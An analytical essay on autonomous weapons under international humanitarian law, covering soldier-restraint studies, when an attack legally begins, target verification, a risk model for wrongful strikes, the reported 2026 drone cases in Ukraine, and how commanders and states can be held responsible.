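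Other parts of the Lavender case do not apply to autonomous weapons. Lavender reportedly assessed people from intelligence data, so its alleged error rate does not indicate how well a munition recognises a tank. The 20-second figure also applies to a reviewer who sees each name. The commander of an autonomous weapon does not approve individual targets, so has no such check to rush or do carefully.

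### Whether soldiers can learn restraint

In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as other soldiers.

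Most respondents had received some ethics training, yet 28 per cent of the soldiers and 31 per cent of the marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. This suggests a gap that better training could fill. But the survey cannot show whether combat caused the misconduct, because respondents answered only once and it relied on what they chose to admit.

Warner and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2011) tested a training programme in an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers that was roughly halfway through 15 months of heavy fighting in Iraq. Between December 2007 and January 2008, the brigade's leaders showed soldiers film clips and discussed with them how to treat non-combatants. The researchers compared an anonymous survey of 397 soldiers before the training with one of 421 soldiers from the same brigade three months after it.

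| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

These are large changes for a modest programme. However, the study had no untrained brigade for comparison, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so the soldiers may have behaved better partly because they were in less danger. They had also learned from the training what their leaders wanted to hear, which may have influenced their answers even in an anonymous survey. The amount and intensity of combat remained the strongest predictor of misconduct. After the training, about four in ten soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade.

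The political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed cadets at West Point and in the Army's university programme for officers, and found that more intensive instruction in the norms of war went with stronger support for restraint. This is encouraging for relying on commanders, but cadets' survey answers may not predict the orders they would give during operations.

The ICRC has changed its advice on how to get fighters to follow the law. A 2004 ICRC study found that fighters often know the rules but find reasons to break them, and it recommended relying on clear orders and sanctions more than on appeals to values. *Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), which drew on research into the Australian and Philippine armies and armed groups in several countries, concluded that the law works better when soldiers also connect it with their own values and sense of honour. Informal influences such as peers, nicknames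 and marching songs can strengthen or undo official training.

These studies concern soldiers who might hit a prisoner or wreck a house. An officer who doubts a weapon's software has no one in front of him to be angry at or feel sorry for. He is tempted instead to treat a lack of information as evidence that the weapon will work, for example by assuming that a munition tested in a desert will also work in farmland. None of the studies tested whether training helps officers avoid this mistake. The Iraq results suggest that leaders influence how soldiers behave, so a brigade commander who praises a subordinate for calling off a doubtful launch may encourage restraint more than another lecture on the law would.

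### Does human weakness favour machines?

Trabucco and Heller draw a different lesson from the research on stress. They argue that critics of autonomous weapons compare real machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and thinks calmly. Real soldiers make serious mistakes. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. A machine doesn't tire, feel fear or get angry, and it can wait for a better look at a target because it has no instinct to save itself.

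Heller argues that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. In Heller's view, soldiers' compassion does not change this conclusion, because anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good. Trabucco and Heller add that if a state had an autonomous weapon that was better at distinguishing military targets from civilians, the duty to take precautions would then require the state to use it.

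They are more cautious about the present, conceding that object recognition still has trouble in dense cities and that machine judgement lags behind human judgement. One of their examples of progress is a security scanner that is nearly 95 per cent accurate at detecting weapons on people passing through a doorway, a much easier task than finding a rifle on a hillside. They mainly ask for research that compares people and machines on the same tasks, situation by situation. Where a machine cannot comply with the law, they would let it attack only categories that are unquestionably lawful targets, which is close to the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature.

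Automation might not have prevented the Vincennes shootdown, even though the ship's computer had the right altitude throughout and the crew misreported it. A machine would still have needed instructions for dealing with an unidentified aircraft that flew straight at the ship and did not answer. If frightened officers had written those instructions after the attack on the Stark, the machine might have fired without misreading anything. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, overly broad criteria in the software contributed to the deaths of a friendly crew.

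Heller argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people set before activation and decide nothing themselves, contrary to critics who object to machines deciding to kill. Operational pressure can therefore affect the people who set the rules, even if it cannot affect the machine.

In the earlier example of an area where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, a brigade might start with the stricter threshold and lose a battle, after which its commander returns to the looser one to find more tanks. The software would then recognise 25 more of the 100 tanks but raise 188 more false alarms. The weapon has no fear or fatigue, but it would apply the looser setting in every strike until someone changed it back.

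A person who sets an autonomous weapon's limits in advance usually has more time than one who faces an incoming aircraft, and can ask for advice. But an exhausted staff officer who enters a bad setting can affect a whole operation, whereas an exhausted gunner makes one bad shot at a time.

Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", in which people establish before use that a weapon is good enough. This would move the decision further from the battle, to officials who are not in danger. But a ministry that has spent years on a weapon, or fears that a rival will field one first, is also under pressure to accept a doubtful test result.

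### Limits that the officer cannot waive

An army can leave restraint to the person in charge or set some limits in advance, either as rules or as physical barriers. Iran had a rule against firing without contact with the coordination centre, but the launcher still worked when an operator broke it and shot down Flight 752. If the launcher had needed a code from the centre, the airliner would probably not have been shot down.

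The same lock would prevent a missile unit from firing if an enemy cut the communications it needs to receive the code. Attackers usually target air defences first, so the crew might well die waiting. Commanders who expect a real attack will want to remove such a lock, and they may be right to. Every fixed limit has a similar drawback and can fail in its own way.

| Limit | What it guards against | How it can still fail |
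|---|---|---|
| The weapon shuts down after a set time | The wish to keep searching when no target appears | The commander launches another one, or sets a longer time at the start |
| The software excludes a forbidden area | The wish to follow a target towards a town | Headquarters shrinks the area, or the weapon is wrong about where it is |
| A senior officer must approve | Haste by the person at the controls | The senior officer hears the same mistaken report, or cannot be reached |
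| The weapon needs a code before it can fire | Someone ignoring the approval rule | The link fails, and crews learn to keep a code ready |

Senior approval did not help on the Vincennes. Rogers asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for permission to engage, and Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Less was aboard another ship and had no usable live data link, so he knew only what the Vincennes told him, which was that an F-14 was approaching. A second opinion is much more useful if it rests on separate information. For an autonomous weapon, that could mean a senior officer who sees the test reports and the traffic estimate directly, rather than a summary from the unit that wants to launch.

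A ban on firing into certain areas can fail if the weapon has the wrong heading. The Iranian unit that shot down flight 752 had a direction system misaligned by 105 degrees. If its software had blocked shots towards the airport's departure route, it would have protected the wrong part of the sky, and the airliner would still have appeared to come from Iraq. A geographic limit therefore needs an independent check of the weapon's position and heading, and the weapon should hold fire if that check disagrees with its own readings.

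Fogarty proposed a simpler limit. The United States would tell Iran that U.S. ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Even a tired crew can check an aircraft's height quickly. But the proposal made civilians responsible for staying out of danger, and an aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas could not reach that height before it was over the water unless it first circled over land.

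Time limits suit a search munition because the commander usually loses only the chance of a strike when the weapon shuts down. They help less with a defensive gun. A ship's crew that switches off its Phalanx after an hour loses its protection in the second hour, when the danger may be greater.

Whether a limit holds under pressure depends largely on who can loosen it and how quickly. If the commander who wants the strike can also extend the weapon's operating time or shrink the forbidden area, the limit holds only as long as the commander's restraint does. An army can slow such changes by requiring approval from someone outside the operation, recording the reason and returning to the stricter setting after each mission, but commanders should be able to tighten a limit without permission.

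Even these arrangements depend on people higher up. According to Abraham's sources, the number of civilian deaths accepted in Gaza rose because of an army decision rather than junior officers breaking a rule. The US directive allows a waiver for urgent military need, which is when the pressure is greatest. A treaty limit would be harder to loosen, because a government would have to break its word publicly or withdraw, and neither happens on the spot during an operation.

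## Whether lawfulness can be settled when the weapon is switched on

A commander who knows the weapon well and resists pressure to launch carelessly may still decide too early that an attack is lawful. Lawyers disagree about which legal duties a person can complete before an autonomous weapon has found a target. Their answers affect how long the weapon may search and whether someone has to keep watching it.

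### When an attack begins

Most of the rules on targeting apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The definition leaves open when an attack begins. This hardly matters for a rifle, because the decision, the shot and the hit are seconds apart. But if a munition searches for two hours, the attack could begin when someone activates it, when it reaches the search area or when it selects a target.

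The ICRC holds that each engagement of a particular person or object is a separate attack, and that every such attack starts when a person switches the weapon on. It argues that only people may judge lawfulness and that, since nobody intervenes after activation, they have to do it by then. It also points to the 1996 rules on landmines, which apply several of an attacker's duties to the laying of a mine, long before anything sets it off.

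Sari objects that the first reason depends on an assumption about who must judge that the law of targeting does not require. The comparison with mines is a stronger argument, although states wrote the rules on mines for one kind of weapon and may not have meant them to define an attack in general.

The 2021 SIPRI study sets out other possible starting points for an attack. An attack might begin when someone or something is directly endangered, which could be when the weapon is activated, when its software identifies a possible target, or when it selects one. If the attack instead begins with the act that triggers it, activation is probably the closest equivalent to laying a mine. Even then, there may be an exception for a weapon activated far away that starts searching only on arrival. The United States told the Geneva group in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

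An attack could be said to begin when the commander activates the weapon or when the software selects a target, and both views create problems. Under the first, the commander has to judge strikes that may never happen, on objects that have not yet arrived. Under the second, the rules on attack start to apply at a point when no person is involved.

### What it takes to verify a target

Sari starts from the duty of target verification instead. Article 57 requires attackers to check "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the actual objects and not the class they belong to. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military, the attacker must still check that the object the sensor has detected is a launcher and not a lorry.

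Drafts of the rule from 1958 and 1973 and judgments of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia support this reading. In *Strugar*, on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges would not let the defence use the character of the zones where attacks took place to establish that the attacks were lawful.

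Sari divides verification into four elements:

- **Information gathering:** finding out what the object is and what is happening around it.
- **Reliability assessment:** judging how far to trust that information.
- **Legal characterisation:** deciding whether such an object is a lawful target.
- **Individuation:** confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the other three steps apply.

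In NATO's targeting process, staff may decide that an object in a target file is a lawful target weeks before the attack, and the crew then has to identify the real object just before firing. Danish and Norwegian military manuals specify that an object's presence on the approved list does not complete the duty to verify it, and the British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a target once the unit has moved out. Armies therefore already accept that a legal judgement can go out of date.

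A commander who activates an autonomous weapon cannot carry out individuation, because there is no particular object yet. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty at activation.

That does not make the weapon unlawful. In Sari's view, Article 57 binds the people who plan or decide on an attack but does not require them to perform every step themselves. The law presumes that a doubtful object is civilian, and software can apply that presumption by holding fire when a match is too weak. If people could check the target more reliably than the software, they must do so where feasible, other things being equal. But if involving them would delay the attack until the military advantage was lost, a sufficiently capable machine could carry out all four elements.

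This analysis creates a dilemma for the ICRC. If only people may make legal assessments, and one of those assessments concerns the particular object, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

The ICRC could reply that commanders verify in advance by making sure that nothing that would be unlawful to attack can match the target profile. If the only ships in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, any ship the weapon selects will be one, and a separate check adds little. This reply works only where the area contains nothing else that could match the profile, so the ICRC's limits on place, time and type of target are very important to its argument.

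It is also a demanding standard for the commander. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military, and instead required them to do everything feasible to verify this. The ICRC's requirement that users "ensure" that every possible strike complies with the law is closer to the rejected wording, though it covers only changes that users could reasonably foresee.

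Sari's reading also has a weakness, because a machine's match is useful as verification only if somebody has established how often such matches are wrong. The commander has to find that out before launch, along with what else is in the area, and so has about as much to learn as on the ICRC's reading. SIPRI made a similar observation about the wider dispute over delegating legal judgements to machines, noting that both camps expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

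### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies the four elements to two model systems based on real weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The SPICE-250, made by the Israeli company Rafael, is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and deep learning. In the model, it searches an area for targets such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It is less autonomous in ordinary use, because a pilot normally assigns each bomb a particular target. But Rafael has said that users' policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find that target.

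| Element | Harpy | SPICE-250, as a search weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile a library of hostile radar signals; the weapon detects signals in the area | People prepare a profile of each class of target; the weapon looks for candidates with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | People set how close a match must be; the weapon makes the comparison | People set how certain a match must be; the weapon scores each candidate |
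| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which classes are lawful targets |
| Individuation | The weapon matches one emitter and dives at once | The weapon picks one object, sometimes from several, tracks it and confirms the match before striking |

In both models, people decide what kinds of object the weapon may attack, and the weapon determines whether a particular object is one of them. The SPICE-250 takes over more of this task than the Harpy does. The Harpy searches for the radar emission that defines its class of target, and it breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250 uses visual features as a proxy for the legal category, and it has to keep tracking the right object from detection to impact. Sari adds that a weapon that adjusted its own profiles or thresholds would partly remake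 the legal judgement it was supposed to apply.

The division is less clear than it looks in the table, even for the Harpy. If both armies own the same model of radar, the signal does not show whose it is. A camera might correctly identify a self-propelled gun that another strike wrecked the day before. The gun belongs to a lawful class, but it is not a military objective because destroying it again offers no military advantage. People can approve a class of target beforehand, but some of the facts that make a particular object lawful to attack may exist only at the time of the strike.

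### Proportionality and the duty to cancel

Sari argues that if the weapon chooses the target, proportionality applies only after activation. Until then nobody knows what the weapon will hit or who will be nearby, so nobody can compare the harm with the advantage. The attacker must still comply and has three ways to do so.

The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and needs a radio link. The software can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but almost all lawyers agree that current systems cannot do this adequately. Or the weapon can hold fire whenever a strike might harm civilians or their property. This last option is the least technically demanding, but it rules out many lawful strikes, and a strike in nearly any inhabited place would put some civilian property at risk.

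Sari probably goes too far in saying that the proportionality rule does not apply at all before the weapon has selected a target. The rule forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and people can form expectations from averages. If a munition with a small warhead is searching for tanks on an empty moor, one estimate is enough for every tank. In a town, one tank may be in a car park and the next outside a hospital, so the average expected harm can be acceptable even when one of the strikes would be clearly excessive.

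The ICRC's early starting point gives civilians more protection through the duty to cancel an attack, because the duty applies for the whole search if the attack begins at activation. If the attack begins only when the software selects a target, the duty may apply for a few seconds, and until then the attacker would have only the more general duty of constant care to spare civilians.

Either way, the duty depends on something, such as the presence of a school bus, becoming apparent to a person, which can't happen if nobody is watching. According to SIPRI, some states and experts infer from the duty of constant care that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Others say that attackers need only take the precautions feasible at the time, but have not said whether that means when someone activates the weapon or when it reaches its targets.

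### Why area and time matter so much

An invented example shows how quickly an advance decision can become unsafe. A weapon is searching for enemy vehicles in an area that civilian vehicles enter at 0.2 per square kilometre per hour. The software mistakes 2 per cent of these civilian vehicles for targets, and each such mistake is called a wrongful trigger.

**chance of at least one wrongful trigger = 1 − e^(−r × m × A × T)**

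Here *r* is the rate at which civilian vehicles enter, *m* is the share the software misreads, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the time in hours, and *e* is about 2.718.

| Area | Time | Civilian vehicles expected | Average number misread | Chance of at least one wrongful trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 4 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 50 km² | 2 hours | 20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 10 km² | 12 hours | 24 | 0.48 | 38% |
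| 50 km² | 12 hours | 120 | 2.40 | 91% |

The software and traffic rate are the same in every row, but a commander with good reason to accept the first row could not use the same reasoning to accept the last.

Better software could bring the last row down to 8 per cent only if it cut the error rate from one vehicle in 50 to one in 1,500. Showing this would take about 4,500 independent trials without an error. Using the weapon over a smaller area and for less time would also lower the figure, without new software.

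The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently and at a steady rate, that none is in the area at the start, and that the weapon stays active and able to fire throughout. A single Harpy that finds a real target after ten minutes explodes and poses no further risk, so the figures better fit a group of munitions or a vehicle with several missiles.

It also assumes that the weapon classifies each vehicle once and that its errors are unrelated. If it classifies every vehicle ten times, with a separate 2 per cent chance of error each time, the risk in the first row rises from 8 to about 52 per cent. If the 120 vehicles in the last row travel in convoys of five identical lorries, and the software classifies all five the same way, the chance of any mistake falls to about 38 per cent, but each mistake puts five lorries at risk.

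The law sets no maximum percentage, but the ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if users could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Users could certainly expect this at 91 per cent, but whether they could at 8 per cent is open to argument.

A test applied only to individual targets can miss this difference. If there were ten enemy vehicles in the larger area and the software recognised 95 per cent of them, it would produce on average 9.5 correct triggers and 2.4 wrongful ones over 12 hours, so about 80 per cent would be correct. Norway's manual allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target. Each trigger would pass that test, although the mission as a whole would very probably hit a civilian vehicle. Sari favours a standard of certainty that varies with the military advantage and the danger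 of a mistake. That would help, but somebody would still have to add up the risk over the whole mission before launch.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test in which autonomous drones apparently killed Russian soldiers. The quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode meant to find and attack any target in a given area, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers, and the Ukrainians inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them.

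The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from the manufacturer, and the soldiers could have died in some other way. The date is also unclear, since *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) places the test about two years earlier, which would be 2024, but also during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which suggests 2023. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (Lrytas, 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy called it a test that Ukraine never put into wider use. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

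If the account is right, people chose the area and launched the drones, but nobody chose the individual targets. Сизов writes that the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered the area, so nobody could have called them back. The public accounts don't specify who approved the test, how long the drones were meant to search, or what their software classified as a target.

Kokhanovskyy's own description was "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The remark appears in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece that puts the number of drones at ten.

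On the ICRC's reading, the person who launched the weapons had to be satisfied that everyone the weapons might hit would be a lawful target throughout the flight. If civilians had left that part of the front, the commander could reasonably have ruled out hitting one, but no commander could have ruled out that a soldier would be wounded or surrender during the flight.

Sari's reading raises much the same doubt. If the drones really attacked anything they found, people had treated an entire area as a lawful target, and the software did little more than detect people in it. The *Milošević* judgment counts against classifying people by zone, though SIPRI notes that some states presume anyone in a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. The test would be easier to defend if the software could recognise and spare soldiers who were out of the fight, but nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description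 suggests that it could.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Ukraine regards these as the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation.

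According to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), the claim that artificial intelligence chose the final target comes from the Ukrainian military and investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and several others. They had unusually good evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer whose object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable.

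More is known about the human decision in this case than in the one near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that Russian operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it flew without a link to the operators. If they chose that particular station and the software only had to find the tanks there, the drone was close to an ordinary guided missile. If they merely told it to look for such tanks in part of the city, it was selecting its own target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the second view, writing that the operators selected a category of target.

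CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments. The deaths therefore do not seem to have resulted from a recognition error, since a piloted drone can also hit a wall.

The dispute over timing therefore matters less in this case than the choice of target. On both readings, people have to decide before launch whether a petrol station is a military objective, for instance because it fuels army vehicles. If this was an ordinary station, the attack was already unlawful at launch, and even a perfect recognition system would not have made it lawful. If the station did serve the army, the planners still had to consider the harm to people nearby from an explosion among the fuel tanks or a crash on the way.

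The ICRC's proposed rules would have prohibited this use whatever the station supplied, because civilians were nearby and fuel tanks of this kind are not military by nature.

### Supervision, recall and expiry

SIPRI found that states generally accept that the less predictable the surroundings are, the closer in time to the strike the legal judgement must be made. They have not agreed how close. Several arrangements can keep an advance decision valid for longer, though they work in different ways and some are easy to overrate.

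Supervision reduces the number of mistakes that end in a strike. In the example of 50 square kilometres and 12 hours, a supervisor who stopped nine out of ten wrongful strikes would cut the risk from 91 to about 21 per cent. Nine out of ten is optimistic, because the supervisor has to notice the software's mistake and react before impact. A weapon that dives as soon as it finds a match, like the Harpy, leaves less time for this than one that tracks its target first.

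Being able to recall a weapon is useful even if nobody can see the target. Headquarters may learn that refugees have started using a road inside the search area and order the weapon to stop. The order is a brief command and doesn't require continuous video, so it may be possible over a poor link. But someone has to be responsible for passing on the information. In the Patriot and Iranian shootdowns, the people with useful information often could not reach the people operating the weapon.

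An expiry time is the most dependable of these arrangements because it works without a communications link. The commander should set it according to what is going to change. If a market opens at nine, authority to strike should end well before then, even if the weapon has been searching for only 20 minutes. An advance control directive could list such events alongside the maximum number of hours.

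Renewing an approval reduces the risk of a wrongful trigger only if the commander looks at new information each time and sometimes refuses. Suppose a commander approves a search of 10 square kilometres for two hours and renews the approval five times. If nothing else changes, the chance of a wrongful trigger over the 12 hours is 38 per cent, the same as if the commander had approved all 12 at once. If the refugees on the road raised civilian traffic fivefold, the risk for the next two hours would be 33 per cent instead of 8, and the earlier approval would be a poor basis for renewing.

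The law may also require a new decision when someone changes the weapon's instructions. SIPRI suggests that altering the target profile during a mission could end one attack and begin another, which would presumably need a new legal assessment. Resuming a suspended attack might not need one. An army would be wise to require a new assessment in both cases, because whatever prompted the suspension may also have changed the facts the approval was based on.

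### When the radio link fails

Supervision, recall and most forms of fresh approval depend on a radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for making drones autonomous. In both Ukrainian cases, the drones were reportedly out of contact by the time they attacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once contact is lost, only what people did before launch can make a difference.

Before launch, someone has to decide whether the weapon will stop attacking if the link fails or carry on until its authority expires. The supervised weapon in the earlier example had a risk of 21 per cent over 12 hours. If its link fails after six hours, the risk for the whole mission is about 11 per cent with the weapon set to stop, and about 73 per cent with it set to carry on without a supervisor.

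Stopping lets an enemy disarm the weapon with a jammer. As with time limits, this military disadvantage is much easier to accept for a munition that hunts vehicles than for a gun that defends a ship.

If a weapon will keep attacking without its communications link, a commander deciding whether to launch it cannot count on being able to supervise or recall it. Where jamming is likely, the area and time limit must be acceptable even if nobody can intervene after launch.

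## Whether anyone can be held responsible for a bad advance decision

If a weapon keeps attacking after its radio link has failed, launching it is the last decision anyone makes about the strike. If the strike goes wrong, a court or an army can look for fault only among the people who made, prepared or pressed for that decision.

Holding a commander responsible is meant partly to punish a careless activation and partly to make later commanders more careful. An inquiry should also establish what went wrong, so that the army can change its training, its software or its limits on use. These aims can conflict, because people who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet.

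In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander orders a major to stop an enemy supply column within half an hour. The major activates several munitions that search for army lorries. Their makers tested them in dry, open country, but snow now covers the area. The munitions strike a convoy of civilian lorries and kill nine people.

### War crimes and the guilty mind

A war crime requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to direct an attack at civilians "intentionally", even if the attack hurts nobody. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" and requires death or serious injury. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), examines how these standards apply when the weapon finds its own target.

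Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Seeing a risk and going ahead anyway falls between intent and carelessness. Common-law systems, such as the British and American ones, call this recklessness if the risk is unjustifiable. Many European systems use the term *dolus eventualis*, which usually means that the person also accepted the harm or did not care about it.

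| What the major knew | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit the convoy, or was practically certain that the munitions would hit it | War crime | War crime |
| Knew that nobody had tested the munitions in snow and that civilians were on the road, and took the chance | Disputed; many scholars say no | Arguably a war crime |
| Never opened the manual, which warned against using them in snow | No war crime | No war crime |
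| Believed the brigade's false assurance that they had passed tests in snow | No war crime | No war crime |

The main dispute is whether the major who took the chance is criminally liable. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view. The Rome Statute does not mention recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the *Katanga* case, in which the International Criminal Court declined to extend liability to people who merely foresaw and accepted a risk. Bo and colleagues treat the question as open, partly because "intentionally" in the article on war crimes may not correspond to the general test in Article 30. National law can also set a lower standard.

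A lower standard might still fail to cover many commanders. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises a 2021 article by Marta Bo, who argues that most cases would not meet even the *dolus eventualis* test, because autonomy changes how the people involved perceive what they are doing. A major whose screen shows every system as ready might never think about civilians on the road.

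Even with proof of recklessness, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the major directed an attack at civilians, since the major was targeting an enemy column. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, though it can help to prove intent. Launching a disproportionate attack is a crime, but only if the major knew that the harm would be excessive, or "clearly" excessive under the Rome Statute. A major who only hoped to avoid such harm would not meet that knowledge requirement.

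The legal question changes again if the major had a video link, saw the munitions turn towards the convoy and did nothing. Legal systems differ on whether failing to stop an attack is the same as launching one, and the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule. According to *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022), liability for failing to act seems to exist only for crimes that require a particular result. The Protocol's crimes therefore fit this case better than the Statute's.

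### When ignorance protects the commander

An officer who understands these rules might prefer not to read the test report, because knowing less reduces the risk of criminal liability. A major who learns about the snow from the report and launches anyway may be a war criminal, but one who never reads it is at most negligent, which is not enough for a war crime under either treaty.

Written limits on use can weaken that protection. Bo and colleagues point out that legal reviewers can put their findings into the weapon's manual, and that using the weapon outside those limits can help to prove intent or knowledge. But ignoring the manual doesn't by itself prove that the major expected civilians to die. It would be better evidence of that if the manual gave the reason for the limit, for example that the software often mistakes civilian lorries for military ones in snow.

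A documented training duty would go further. Suppose the army requires anyone who activates the munition to first pass a practical test on it and sign a list of the conditions its testers did not cover. If snow is on the list, the major can hardly claim ignorance, because a court has the signed list as evidence of what the major knew. If the court believes that the major forgot, the signature does not turn that negligence into a war crime, but a disciplinary board can still treat it as a clear breach of duty.

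A vague record, such as a certificate of attendance, could instead protect the major, much as following procedure protected the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

The brigade's false assurance raises the question of whether commanders may rely on what they are told. Bo and colleagues accept that users may assume a weapon's builders and testers acted in good faith, since nobody can check everything. Miller, a US Army lawyer, adds in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on an assurance they should have known was unreliable. Miller would let the army discipline the higher commander for failing to train subordinates on what the weapon can do. Missing training records would then count against the brigade commander instead of protecting everyone.

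### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report them. Anyebe, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Command Responsibility under International Humanitarian Law*, quotes a stricter test from the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, which requires the commander to have had at least some general information pointing to possible crimes.

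"Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so many lawyers hope it will solve the problem of the guilty mind. It works if the subordinate is a person. If a major wanted to hit a convoy, and the brigade commander had seen signs of this and did nothing, the commander is liable too.

Command responsibility works badly if the subordinate is a munition. The doctrine holds a superior responsible for someone else's crime, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. An army cannot punish a machine either. Some lawyers would still say that a commander has effective control over a weapon if the commander can monitor it in real time and stop it. On that test, the doctrine would not cover a weapon after it loses its radio link, when the advance decision matters most.

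Under Miller's broader reading of the doctrine, a commander could be liable for limits of the weapon that she should have known about. That would be a sensible rule, but Article 28 concerns what a commander should have known about crimes by her forces, not about faults in their equipment. If the major was merely careless, there is usually no war crime for the brigade commander to have prevented.

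The doctrine is more useful after the first bad strike. Commanders must report possible violations and make sure someone investigates them. Miller argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time, so a brigade that kept using the munitions in snow without an inquiry could face criminal liability. Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army whom Miller interviewed, says the test is whether "the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable".

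This reasoning depends on how quickly commanders learn of earlier failures. A second brigade may not hear about the convoy for weeks, and munitions with the same software could repeat the mistake several times in one afternoon. The next failure might also happen in fog, and the commander would call it new. An army that wants to hold commanders to Miller's standard has to send every incident report to every unit that uses the weapon.

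### Military discipline

An army can punish negligence without proving a war crime. American military law defines simple negligence as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. Bo and colleagues report that some states go further and can punish certain war crimes even if the offender was only negligent. Others treat a failure to gather precise information about a target as an administrative or disciplinary offence.

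Discipline is therefore the most direct way to punish the major who never read the manual. The army might reprimand the major or remove them from command, and in some countries a prosecutor could also bring charges over the deaths.

The order to hurry would matter a great deal, because a disciplinary board would have to decide what a careful officer could have checked in half an hour. Reading a page about snow takes a minute, but finding out who is on the road could take longer than the major had. Bo and colleagues add that automation bias and badly designed controls can keep users from noticing a risk, which makes negligence harder to prove.

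The board is also part of the army that gave the order, and its members may not want to examine the deadline. After the Vincennes shootdown, even a private letter of censure was set aside.

### Compensation from the state

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the general rules in 2001. A state that breaches an international obligation must end the breach, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation for the injury. A claim against the state does not require the major's conviction, so it could help the families whatever the major knew.

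West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, relies on state responsibility when no individual is at fault. West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, distinguishes malfunctions, which are unforeseeable hardware failures, from errors, which are unforeseeable software failures. No one is criminally liable for either, but West argues that a state that wants the benefits of autonomous weapons accepts the risk of software errors and so is responsible for the unlawful attacks they cause.

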